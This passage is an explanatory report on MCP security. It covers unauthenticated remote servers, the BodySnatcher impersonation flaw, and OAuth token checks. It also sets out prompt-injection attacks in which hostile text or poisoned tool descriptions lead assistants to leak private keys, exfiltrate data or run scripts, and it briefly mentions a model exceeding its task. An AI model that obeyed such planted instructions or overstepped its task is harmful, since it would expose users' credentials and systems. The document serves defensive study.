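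Remote servers have also become common. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* that 31,326 of the 49,562 entries in the official MCP registry in October 2026 listed a usable remote address. They contacted a random 1,000 of these without credentials; 626 answered an opening request and 292 refused for lack of authentication. They did not call any tools, so some of the 626 may ask for a login when a tool is called.

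*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers in a sample drawn from search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication. Another 29% accepted a fixed token or key, which keeps strangers out but doesn't let the server tell apart programs that share it. The remaining 30.45% used OAuth, a standard way for a user to log in and grant a program limited access.

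Padilla reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth. This figure isn't comparable with the 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. The 414 also came from a set of 640 confirmed servers, and may overrepresent servers that let anyone in, since a tester without credentials may find those easier to audit.

MCP's history probably explains part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues note that the first version did not require authentication for remote servers, because the protocol began as a way to connect programs on one machine. Padilla adds that developers often put servers on cheap hosting platforms that give each one a public address and leave access control to the developer. Code that was safe as a subprocess can therefore go online with no check on its callers.

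Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of unauthenticated servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sign of sensitive data, but one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

These surveys of live servers didn't check whether the code saves one user's login for everyone, and Huang and colleagues examined the code without looking for running copies. Multiplying the 46.4% by any of the percentages for live servers would therefore give a number with no clear meaning. A better estimate would require testing deployed servers with two accounts, with permission from the servers' operators.

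### When a server accepts weak proof of identity

To fix this, Huang and colleagues propose tying each login to one caller when a session opens, then checking every tool call against that session. Their example code shows how easily this can go wrong, because it identifies the caller by a name that the client itself supplies.

The July 2026 version of MCP also removed the opening handshake and the session identifier that this remedy uses, though older servers can still apply it. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues could observe the protocol version of 549 servers, and 400 of those responded only to the older handshake.

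A flaw in ServiceNow's system for tracking IT requests let callers in with weak proof of identity. Its discoverers named the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, BodySnatcher. It affected ServiceNow's own chat interface rather than an MCP server.

Companies can connect ServiceNow's chatbot to outside services such as Slack. AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, describes two steps that in principle identify each caller. The outside service presents a fixed secret, and ServiceNow then links the person in the conversation to a ServiceNow account, so that the chatbot acts with that person's permissions.

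The connections that ServiceNow added for AI agents weakened both steps. They came with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company with those connections active. They also required only an email address to link a person to an account. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator, without a password or a second login step.

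AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, because the attacker could send messages but couldn't see the replies. The AI agents made it much more serious. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table, and Costello showed that an outsider could use it to create an administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation first, but it asked in the conversation where the attacker was posing as the administrator, so the attacker could give it.

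ServiceNow confirms in its description for MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) that someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* repeats that score without its own assessment. AppOmni calls the vulnerability, known as BodySnatcher, the most severe AI-driven one yet discovered, but AppOmni sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents.

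AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts. It also replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The agent was acting within the administrator's entitlements, so limiting each user to their own entitlements would not have prevented this attack. AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from an authenticator app, before ServiceNow links a person to an account. That would have stopped the impersonation before the attacker could use an agent.

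## What can an attacker do after taking over the host or client?

The BodySnatcher attacker could impersonate an administrator without access to the administrator's computer. An attacker can also target the host a person uses. What they gain depends on whether they control only the text the model reads, have copied a credential, or control the host program.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant connects to a remote invoice server that also offers a `pay_invoice` tool, and the host asks the bookkeeper to confirm each payment.

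If a supplier's hidden instructions steer the host, the model may propose paying a bank account that the supplier chose. The supplier can forge the contents of a call and influence what the model tells the bookkeeper, perhaps by claiming that Harlow Ltd has changed banks. But the confirmation prompt still displays the account number that would receive the payment, and any log the host keeps still records the call. The supplier can't read anything directly, so it has to get the model to send data out, for example through another tool. The host has relayed messages faithfully, kept its credentials safe and displayed the call accurately. Its only possible failure is in policy enforcement, because no rule stopped a payment to an unfamiliar account.

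An attacker who steals the bookkeeper's access token can call the invoice server from their own computer, read every invoice the bookkeeper may read, and make payments in the bookkeeper's name. The host isn't involved, so no prompt appears and the host's log contains no trace. The attacker can't see the conversation or change the bookkeeper's screen. The server's log may show the calls coming from an unfamiliar network address, but under the bookkeeper's name. The server's operator, rather than the host, may have failed to keep the token safe.

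An attacker who controls the host can break all four duties. They can read the whole conversation and every credential stored in the host. They can display "Pay Harlow Ltd £400?", pay themselves instead when the bookkeeper approves, report success and delete the entry from the host's log. They can't change the records kept by the tool server and the accounting service, and the accounting credential stays on the operator's machine.

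### How an honest tool can leak a private key

An attacker who steers the host can make a non-malicious tool do things far outside its purpose. Huang, Tang and colleagues studied this in local servers in *My Credentials, Please* (2026). They are not the Huang and colleagues who built MCPAuthChecker. The attacker in their study controls only an input to a tool call, such as a file path, through text that the model reads.

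Their main example is Anthropic's server for Git, the program that developers use to track changes to a project's files. One of the server's tools, `git_add`, marks files for inclusion in the next saved version, and another, `git_diff_staged`, displays the changes marked so far. The server is supposed to work within one project folder, but an attacker could get around this:

1. Hostile text leads the model to call `git_add` with a path that points outside the project, to the user's private login key.
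2. The server passes the path to a software library, which copies the key into Git's storage without checking where the file came from.
3. The model calls `git_diff_staged`, and the server returns the contents of the key as an ordinary result.

The operating system allows this because the server runs with the user's permissions. The key is then in the conversation, but the attacker still needs a way to get it out. If someone saves the new version and uploads it to a shared repository, the key is uploaded too. The server's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-27735, by adding files through Git's own command-line program, which rejects paths outside the project.

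A second flaw, CVE-2025-68143, was in `git_init`, which could turn any folder into a Git project. Hostile text could make the model run it on the folder that holds the user's keys. Calls to `git_add` and `git_diff_staged` would then stay inside that project, so a check on their file paths wouldn't catch the attack. The developers removed `git_init`. Their advisory credits another researcher, Yarden Porat, with the first report and one of the paper's co-authors with the patch.

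Huang, Tang and colleagues call the general problem filesystem capability laundering and define it by comparing two sets. For a tool t and a set of inputs a, let E(t, a) be the files that the tool reads or writes. Let A(t) be all the inputs an attacker can steer. Everything the attacker can reach through the tool is then

Reach(t) = ⋃ E(t, a), taken over every a in A(t).

Let B(t; d) be the file access that tool t's description and setup d justify. The tool launders access if Reach(t), the file access it actually has, includes anything outside B(t; d).

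The laundering test resembles the entitlement condition but can give a different answer. Suppose a Git server can read a developer's login key, and only that developer can call the server. It meets the entitlement condition because the developer is allowed to read the key, but it fails the laundering test because reading login keys isn't part of a Git tool's job. An attacker steering the host can use the server to read the key without exceeding the user's rights.

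An attentive user might notice the strange path in the approval prompt for `git_add`, but once `git_init` has run, the later calls can look routine.

To find more such tools, the researchers built a program called MCP-FSD. They started from 21,097 listings in nine registries and managed to run and classify 4,806 servers. Language models flagged possible flaws in 2,818 of the 4,292 servers whose code they analysed. For selected tools, MCP-FSD planted a fake secret outside the folders the tool should need and ran three tests. The attack had to expose the secret without a sandbox and fail inside one, and a normal request had to work inside the sandbox.

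This confirmed 150 cases. In 144 of them, a plain file path was enough, while the other six needed a path hidden in a specially made document or image. In 38 cases, the code contained a check that the attack bypassed.

The 150 can't be converted into a rate for all servers because the researchers tested only selected candidates. A language model also drafted the boundaries of what each tool should need, and nobody measured their accuracy. The researchers conclude that sandboxing reliably contains these attacks, but they counted a case as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped it, which guaranteed a perfect record. The tests do show that a sandbox can often block the attack without breaking the tool's normal work.

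### Seven hosts against four poisoned tools

MCP-FSD's tests begin at the tool call, so they can't show how often a model would make that call in practice. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested the earlier step. In November 2025 they connected seven hosts, which they call clients, to a server with four poisoned tools:

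- An addition tool whose description tells the model to read two files that may contain credentials and put their contents in an extra input, much as in Li and Gao's attack.
- A logging tool that claims priority over all other tools and records what the user asks for.
- An account-balance tool that tells the model to display a "Click here" link, which sends the account number to the attacker.
- A configuration tool that tells the model to download a script and run it.

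In the table, "partial" means that the attack ran but met warnings or limits.

| Host | Read files | Log activity | Disguised link | Run script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
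| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Sixteen of the 28 combinations were safe, but the hosts' own code often contributed little to this. Huang, Huang and colleagues attribute the three safe results for file reading and all four for running scripts to the model's refusal. Five of the hosts accepted tool descriptions without scanning them, and the other two made only partial checks. A host that relies on refusals may therefore become less safe when its user switches to another model.

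The approval prompts in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values. Even a truthful prompt could therefore leave a stolen key out of view.

The researchers conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, but their experiment can't establish this because the hosts ran different models. Cursor used several models under its default setting, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used an older Claude model than most of the others. Li and Gao ran the same models in several hosts and found that the model mattered more.

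The results for running scripts also need careful interpretation. Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed" to, and both refused addresses with obviously suspicious names. These tests are a year old, and any of the seven products may have changed since then.

A model may also exceed its task without being attacked, as Claude did in the 52 actions Anthropic used to test its classifier. Limits on what a host can reach are therefore useful in that case too.

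### When a tool server attacks the client

Several designs described earlier trust the host but not the tool servers, yet a malicious server can make the host unsafe to trust. A client has to process login addresses, redirects and data formats from the server, and a bug in the code that handles them can let the server attack the client without involving the model.

The best-known example is CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote. This small program runs on the user's computer and connects hosts that support only local servers to remote ones. The security company JFrog discovered the flaw and rated it 9.6 out of 10 for severity. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how the attack works:

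1. The user adds a remote server's address to the host's configuration file, and the host starts mcp-remote.
2. The malicious server responds to the first request by demanding a login.
3. mcp-remote asks for the address of the login page, and the server sends back a specially made address.
4. mcp-remote tries to open this address in the user's browser. On Windows it does so through PowerShell, a program for running commands, and PowerShell runs a command hidden in the address.

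JFrog's researchers could run any command this way on Windows. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had limited control over the instructions passed to those programs.

The attack happens while the client is connecting, before the model has called any tool, so approval prompts for tool calls and scans of tool descriptions can't stop it. Connecting to a non-malicious server doesn't fully protect the client either, because an attacker on the same network can replace the server's response with their own if the connection is unencrypted.

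JFrog's original advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected, and version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. Fifteen months later, another flaw emerged at the same stage of the connection, in the coding agent OpenCode. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that a malicious server could run code on a developer's Windows machine when the developer began to sign in. A patch is now available.

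A flaw in MCP's official Python SDK let a malicious server steal login secrets, though not take control of the machine. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes the flaw, based on the maintainers' advisory. When a client needs to log in, it asks the tool server which login service to use, and affected versions of the SDK didn't always check the answer. A malicious server could name the user's real login service but give its own address for the final step, in which the client sends proof of the login to get an access token.

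The client then sent three secrets to the attacker. The client secret is a long-lived password that identifies the application. The authorization code shows that the login service approved the request. The PKCE proof key is a one-time value that normally makes a stolen authorization code useless. With all three, the attacker can request an access token from the real service. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test.

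A user who has to approve the login sees the genuine login page, so nothing looks wrong. Two of the kit's login methods are for unattended programs and require no approval. The severity rating is 7.5 out of 10 for those two methods and 6.5 for the one that involves a person.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but for the unattended methods, upgrading "changes nothing" until the developer also specifies which login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 produces a warning about this, but Python hides it by default, so some developers may have upgraded and wrongly assume they are safe. The flaw affects only applications that use the kit's login methods over HTTP and may connect to a server they don't fully control.

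GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists two more ways a server could misuse clients built with the same kit. The server could redirect a client to another address and make it send credentials there. It could also include a reference to a file on the user's computer in its description of a tool's results, and the client would open that file. The TypeScript kit also had the redirect flaw, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), a German report on five advisories from 20 October 2026. An update stops the redirects, but anyone whose client may already have leaked credentials has to replace them.

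A malicious server can thus cause any of the three failures. It can steer the host with text, steal credentials through a flaw like the one in the Python kit, or compromise the user's machine through a flaw like the one in mcp-remote. A threat model with hostile servers and a trusted host therefore assumes that the client correctly handles hostile data from any server the user adds.

Confining the client would reduce the damage from a mistake. A host starts mcp-remote the same way it starts a local tool server, so a sandbox like AgentBound's could in principle limit which files and programs an injected command can use. The sandbox would be less effective at confining code built into the host.

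### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

The theft of access tokens from Drift in August 2025 shows how much an attacker can do with credentials alone. Drift, which belongs to the software company Salesloft, is a chat agent for company websites. Many customers had given it access tokens for Salesforce, where they stored sales and support records.

According to Salesloft, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connected services. Google's threat intelligence group reported that the attacker used the tokens from 8 to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked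 all of Drift's tokens.

Salesforce received requests with valid tokens for an application that its customers had approved, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attacker didn't need to trick a model or get a user to click anything. Drift's customers couldn't have prevented the theft by securing their own computers, because the tokens were on Drift's systems.

The attacker deleted records of the export jobs, but Salesforce's logs remained, so customers could still investigate. Google advised them to narrow the permissions of connected applications and restrict the network addresses those applications could connect from. Either measure limits what a thief can do with a valid token, but an attacker who controls the application's own machine can connect from an approved address.

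Tokens can also leak from an MCP server. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarises an incident report from Mittwald, a German web-hosting company whose MCP server let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. An attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. The attacker didn't need the customers' passwords because a session token stands for a login that has already taken place. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but David notes that the company's only evidence is the timing in its logs.

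In both incidents, the credentials leaked from a company's systems, not users' computers, so a threat model that covers only the host's storage would miss these leaks. Model Context Protocol rules recommend short-lived access tokens to reduce the harm from leaks. A short lifetime helps less if the thief also has a long-lived client secret, like those exposed by the Python flaw, because the thief may be able to use it to request new tokens until someone changes the secret.

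A stolen credential can be more useful to an attacker when the server checks it poorly. KIberblick describes a flaw in the TypeScript kit that let servers accept tokens issued for other services. If a company's login service issues tokens for both a canteen menu and a payroll tool, an attacker might be able to open the payroll tool with a token stolen from the menu application. The updated kit can check which service a token was issued for, but this check is off by default.

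The Python kit had a similar problem with sessions. GitLab lists a flaw that let anyone with a valid access token send messages in any session whose identifier they had learned. The server didn't check that the token came from the login that had opened the session.

### What full control of the host adds

An attacker who controls the bookkeeper's host can use every server it connects to, whereas someone who steals a single token can use only what that token opens. The attacker can also combine servers, for example by fetching unpaid invoices through one and using another to email customers new bank details from the bookkeeper's address. They can also wait for the bookkeeper to complete a login that requires a second proof of identity, then act in that session.

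If the host is a company's shared chat application, the attacker may get the conversations and stored tokens of everyone who uses it. Giving each user a separate login wouldn't contain this attack, because the host holds all the resulting tokens.

A tool server usually can't detect any of this from the calls it receives, which supports Syed's advice to distrust even a known host's inputs. Hardware attestation, in which a chip in the host's computer certifies what software is running, could help a server detect an altered host, but it wouldn't reveal that someone had steered an unaltered one.

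### Which defences still work

Approval prompts and description scanning usually run in the host, so an attacker who controls the host can switch them off. Someone who uses stolen credentials to call the tools from another computer bypasses them.

A sandbox around a local server runs on the user's computer, so an attacker with the user's permissions can usually start the server without it or open the same files directly. If the operator runs the sandbox on a remote machine, taking over the user's host doesn't remove it, but the sandbox still allows whatever the tool normally does, including payments.

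Token checks confirm that a token is genuine, current and meant for this server, but not who is using it. A steered or compromised host therefore passes these checks by presenting the bookkeeper's real token.

Limits inside the tool can restrict all three attackers. The invoice server could reject payments to any account that the finance director hasn't approved, and cap payments at £2,000 a day. An attacker could still read invoices and make payments within those limits. The limits must run on an operator's machine that the attacker doesn't control, and they don't help when a stolen credential gives direct access to the service behind the tool. Limits inside Drift, for instance, wouldn't have restricted a thief who used its tokens to access Salesforce directly.

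| Defence | Steered host | Stolen credentials used elsewhere | Compromised host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Partly, if the user notices the problem | No | No |
| Description scanning | Partly, but it misses disguised instructions and hostile results | No | No |
| Server sandboxing | Partly, by blocking access the tool doesn't need | Partly, if the attacker's calls go through the sandboxed server | Remote server: partly. Local server: no |
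| Token checks | No | Only if the token has expired, been revoked or belongs to another service | No |
| Limits inside the tool | Yes, beyond the limit | Yes, unless the credential bypasses the tool | Remote server: yes, beyond the limit. Local server: no |

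## How can a tool check what its caller is entitled to?

The payroll tool described earlier failed the entitlement condition because Amira, Ben and Carla could all reach it but had different rights. A server can fix this by identifying the person behind each call and doing only what that person may do. For a caller c, it carries out only actions in P(t) ∩ E(c), meaning those in both sets. These actions are always within E(c), however much the tool's credential allows. The hard part is identifying c, because anyone can write anything in a tool call.

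For remote servers, MCP relies on OAuth. An authorization server, such as a company's login service, identifies the user and issues an access token, which the tool server checks before running the tool.

Suppose Ben connects a desktop assistant to his firm's payroll server. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, the connection goes roughly as follows. The assistant's first request has no token, so the payroll server replies with status 401 and the address of a document that names the login service. The assistant opens the login service in Ben's browser. It asks for permissions, called scopes, and specifies in the `resource` field that the token is for the payroll server. Ben logs in and approves, and the browser returns a one-time code to the assistant, which exchanges it for an access token.

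### A payroll request that the server refuses

Many login services issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens, which consist of a set of fields and a digital signature, encoded as one long string. Decoded, Ben's token might contain these fields:

```json
{"iss": "https://login.firm.example",
 "aud": "https://payroll.firm.example/mcp",
 "exp": 1796464800,
 "sub": "ben",
 "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
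 "scope": "payroll:read"}
```

At 09:40 UTC on 5 December 2026, the assistant sends this token with a request for Carla's salary:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_salary",
            "arguments": {"employee": "carla"}}}
```

The payroll server should check the request in this order:

1. **Issuer.** The server uses the login service's public key to verify the signature, and confirms that `iss` names the login service it relies on. Anyone can type a token that says "ben", so the other fields mean nothing until this check succeeds.
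2. **Expiry.** The number in `exp` counts seconds since the start of 1970 and stands for 10:00 that morning, so the token has 20 minutes left.
3. **Intended recipient.** The `aud` field, short for audience, matches the payroll server's own address. A token for the canteen menu would fail here, even though the same login service signed it.
4. **User and program.** The `sub` field identifies the user as Ben, and `client_id` identifies the assistant as the program acting for him.
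5. **Scope.** Ben has allowed the assistant to use `payroll:read`, which covers `get_salary`. A call that changed a salary would need another scope.
6. **This operation with these arguments.** The server looks up Ben's rights in the firm's records. Ben may read only his own salary, and the request names Carla, so the server refuses it.

The refusal has status 403 rather than 401 because Ben's token is valid. Some tokens are opaque strings with no readable fields, so the server has to query the login service about them.

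MCP has detailed rules for the token and its scopes, but for the last check it only requires servers to implement proper access controls. A server that stopped after checking the scope would follow every token rule and still disclose Carla's salary to Ben. Running all six checks on every call also avoids the fault that MCPAuthChecker reported in 46.4% of the servers it scanned.

People easily confuse scopes with entitlements. A scope records what a user lets a program do, and a user can't lend a right they don't have. If S is the set of actions that the token's scopes cover, the server should carry out only

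P(t) ∩ E(Ben) ∩ S.

The scope protects Ben from the assistant, because an assistant with only `payroll:read` can't change a salary even if hostile text steers it. The entitlement check protects other people by refusing requests that Ben isn't entitled to make.

MCP lets a server decide which scopes a request needs based on the request's arguments. The payroll server could therefore define a scope called `payroll:read-all` and answer Ben's request with a 403 that names it. The client should then request a token with that scope added from the login service, a procedure called step-up authorization. This lets programs start with few permissions and request others when they need them. But it protects Carla's record only if the login service refuses to issue `payroll:read-all` to Ben. If the service only shows Ben a consent prompt, he can approve the request himself.

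### Why the client's name proves nothing

A server can't rely on the optional client name in an MCP request, in a field called `clientInfo`, to admit only approved assistants, because the sender chooses the name and nobody signs it. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the fund that now looks after MCP, a developer calls a server from the command line under the name "curl-client". The field is still useful for statistics and debugging.

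The `client_id` in the token is better evidence because the login service put it there. In MCP's preferred scheme, this identifier is a web address where the program's maker publishes a description of the program. The description lists the addresses where the login service may send one-time codes, so an impostor on the web can't receive a code sent to the real maker's site.

The protection is weaker for desktop programs, which receive their codes at `localhost`, an address that always refers to the user's own machine. Another program on that machine could present the well-known assistant's identifier and wait for the code there. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that the published description cannot prevent this by itself. It requires login services to show the user the hostname that will receive the code, and recommends an extra warning when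 `localhost` is the only such address. A tool server should therefore be cautious about giving a desktop program special rights based on its `client_id`.

### Why a server may not pass the token on

The payroll server gets its figures from the firm's HR service. MCP forbids it from forwarding Ben's token to that service, a practice called token passthrough, even though the simplest code would do this and leave the access check to the HR service. A server must accept only tokens issued for itself, and must use a separate token for any service behind it.

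Forwarding works only if both services accept the same token, which lets each service use the tokens it receives to call the other. If the canteen's menu server also received such tokens, an attacker who took it over could present employees' tokens to the HR service. When every token names one recipient, a token stolen from the menu server works only there.

Ben's assistant could also use such a token to call the HR service directly. If only the payroll server checked whether Ben was entitled to the record he asked for, the direct call would bypass that check. The Model Context Protocol's security guide gives rate limits as a similar example of a control that can be bypassed this way. It adds that passthrough makes incidents harder to investigate, because the HR service's log may show a request as coming from a different source than the server that forwarded it. According to the guide, even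 a server that only relays calls will probably need its own controls one day, and these are easier to add if the tokens were separate from the start.

The ban depends on the login service marking each token with its recipient, which some login services can't do. Clients must send the `resource` field anyway, so that the marking works once the login service supports it. Until then, the tool server must find another way to verify that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

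### How an old consent cookie lets an attacker in

A separate token for the service behind the tool creates a problem of its own when one server obtains such tokens for many different clients. Suppose the firm runs a proxy server that lets assistants read files at a cloud storage company. The storage company knows the proxy by one fixed client identifier, whichever assistant is calling. The attack in MCP's security guide would then go like this:

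1. Amira connects an assistant through the proxy and approves the access on the storage company's consent screen. The storage company leaves a cookie in Amira's browser, recording consent for the proxy's identifier.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send login codes.
3. The attacker sends Amira a link that starts a login for the new client, and Amira clicks it.
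4. The proxy sends Amira's browser to the storage company under the usual identifier.
5. The storage company finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and approves the request.
6. The proxy issues its own login code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges this code for an access token and reads Amira's files through the proxy.

The storage company made no mistake, since Amira had consented to the proxy. The proxy is the confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it held access for Amira's assistant and used it on behalf of a stranger's program. The PKCE proof key doesn't help either, because the attacker started this login and has the matching key.

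Only the proxy can distinguish the new client from the old one, so the guide requires the proxy to ask for consent. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. If a client isn't on Amira's list, the proxy must show its own consent page before sending the browser to the storage company. The page must name the client, list the access it is requesting and show the address that will receive the code. After clicking the link, Amira would see a request from an unfamiliar program and could refuse it.

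Small mistakes can undo this protection. If the proxy stores Amira's approval in a cookie, the cookie must also identify the client she approved, or the proxy repeats the storage company's error. The proxy also uses a random value to match the browser's return from the storage company to the request that Amira approved. It must set that value only after she approves, or an attacker could craft a link that skips the approval page. The page must not load inside another website, where an attacker could disguise its "approve" button.

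An attacker who registers a client chooses its display name and can pick a familiar one. The receiving address is more reliable because the attacker has to control it, but it helps only users who read it. Few testers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, so some users would probably approve anyway. According to the Model Context Protocol's newer copy of the guide, the July 2026 version deprecates the form of self-registration used in this attack. Proxies that still support it remain exposed.

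### Service accounts and tokens on a user's behalf

The payroll server can get its separate token for the HR service in two ways. It can use a service account, so every request reaches the HR service under the same identity. Or it can use OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) to get a token that lets it act for Ben from the login service.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe how this exchange works. The program presents its own credential together with the user's original token, and the login service issues a new token that identifies the user and the program in separate fields. In the payroll case, it might look like this:

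```json
{"iss": "https://login.firm.example",
 "aud": "https://hr.firm.example",
 "sub": "ben",
 "act": {"sub": "payroll-server"},
 "scope": "salary:read"}
```

The `act` field, short for actor, names the program acting for Ben. The new token doesn't break the passthrough ban, because the login service issued it specifically for the HR service.

The difference matters most when the payroll server has a bug. Suppose its developer forgot to compare Ben's rights with the record he asked for. The HR service's log could then contain either of these lines, depending on the credential:

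```
09:40  payroll-server          GET /salaries/carla  200
09:40  ben via payroll-server  GET /salaries/carla  403
```

The HR service sends the record when the request uses the service account, because `payroll-server` may read everything, but the exchanged token lets the HR service look up Ben's rights itself and refuse.

| | Service account | Token on Ben's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Who the HR service can identify | The payroll server | Ben and the payroll server |
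| Who can check Ben's rights | The payroll server only | Both services |
| What the HR log records | That the payroll server read a salary | That the payroll server asked for Ben |
| Salaries at risk if the payroll server's check fails | All that the account can read | Ben's own, if the HR service checks |
| Can it run with no user present? | Yes | Only if it has a user's token to exchange |

A payroll server with a service account can still record Ben's name in its own log if it checked his token. An investigator has to match that log to the HR service's log by time, which is hard when many people make requests in the same second. Token exchange can also produce a token that names only Ben, with no `act` field. The HR service can then enforce Ben's rights but can't determine whether Ben or a program made the request.

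A service account is the better choice when no person is involved. The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules gave the example of an agent that checks a particular shop's stock. Every caller may see the same figures, so the agent doesn't need to act for a named user.

Some platforms for building agents identify the agent but not the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) examines the documentation of one, Amazon's Bedrock Agents. A Bedrock agent runs under a service role, and Amazon's access system checks every call against that role's permissions, but nothing in the call identifies the user. In a 2026 Gravitee survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys. Gravitee sells software for managing connections between programs, so it has an interest in that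 result, but the result fits Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts of shared agents.

### MCP's authorization rules from 2024 to 2026

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no authorization scheme. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for the March version lists one, based on OAuth 2.1, as a major addition. In that version's main example, the tool server ran the login and issued the tokens itself, although a separate service could do this instead. Servers had to validate tokens, but they didn't yet have to check that a token was meant for them.

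The June 2025 version separated issuing tokens from checking them. An MCP server became an OAuth resource server, which checks tokens that another party issued. Parecki (2025), an identity specialist at the login company Okta, wrote that MCP servers were "no longer responsible for issuing access tokens". Most companies already have a login service, so developers no longer had to build a second one into each tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for June also required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens that worked elsewhere.

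The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol added step-up authorization, according to its *Key Changes* (2025). It also recommended that programs identify themselves by the web address of a published description. By then, servers also had to reject tokens issued for other services.

The July 2026 version mostly closes gaps in the login itself. A client that uses several login services might receive a code from an honest one and send it to a dishonest one, which could then use it. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to compare the login service's name in the response, if there is one, with the name it recorded at the start. This field is called `iss`, like the token's issuer field, but the client checks it without involving a tool server. Login services SHOULD include the name but don't have to, so some logins still go ahead without the comparison.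 A future version is expected to require the name. Clients must also stop reusing one login service's credentials at another.

Some reviews of this field misdate these steps. Otsuka and colleagues date MCP's support for OAuth to January 2026 instead of March 2025, and Surapani and colleagues date the resource-server role to March 2025 instead of June 2025. Surapani and colleagues do correctly point out that OAuth 2.1 was still a draft in August 2026.

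Authorization has stayed optional, and its rules cover only the connection between client and tool server. They don't cover how the payroll server identifies Ben to the HR service.

### Requests that stand alone

The July 2026 version also removed sessions and the session identifier that clients repeated in every request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, requests used to inherit their context from the connection, but each one now includes its protocol version, its operation and its own `Authorization` header. Any copy of the server can handle any request without having received the earlier ones.

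Removing session identifiers from the protocol changes developers' security habits more than the security rules. Clients have had to send the token with every HTTP request since March 2025, even within a session. But a developer could check the token only at the start and then treat the session identifier as proof of who was calling.

Many tools still need to keep data between calls. Suppose Carla prepares the monthly pay run over several steps. The server stores the draft and returns a handle, such as `payrun-1042`, which the model includes as an ordinary input in the next call. The Model Context Protocol's developers prefer handles to hidden session data because the model can read the handle and pass it from one tool to another, according to the protocol's release post.

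The handle is also in the conversation, where others may find it. Carla might share the conversation with Ben, or hostile text might lead the model to send the handle to an outsider. Ben could even guess it, since `payrun-1042` looks like part of a sequence. If he calls `show_pay_run` with Carla's handle, the token checks succeed because his own token is genuine. If the server then finds the draft by the handle alone, he sees everyone's salary.

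The security guide says that servers must not accept a handle as proof of identity. They should store the draft under both the user and the handle, with the user taken from the verified token:

```python
# Unsafe: anyone with the handle gets the draft
draft = drafts[handle]

# Safe: Ben's token and Carla's handle match nothing
draft = drafts[(token.sub, handle)]
```

The guide also recommends long random handles that expire. Randomness stops Ben from guessing a handle but doesn't help if the model reveals it, so linking the handle to the user matters more. The company Backslash Security warns that the protocol doesn't provide this link, so each developer has to add it. If two payroll clerks work on the same pay run, the server needs a list of who may open the draft, since linking the handle to only one of them would lock the other out.

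### When agents call other agents

Ben's request passed through one assistant and one tool server. In larger systems, an agent may pass parts of a task to other agents, some of them at other companies, and the last agent in the chain calls the tool. *AI Identity* and *Authorization Architectures* both review the research on such systems, without testing any, and conclude that existing standards don't cover them.

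Otsuka and colleagues read about 80 sources and identify five gaps:

- **Intent.** Credentials can't show whether an agent is pursuing its user's goal or an attacker's.
- **Repeated delegation.** If agent A hands work to B and B hands it to C, no deployed standard lets the tool verify which person authorized C's call.
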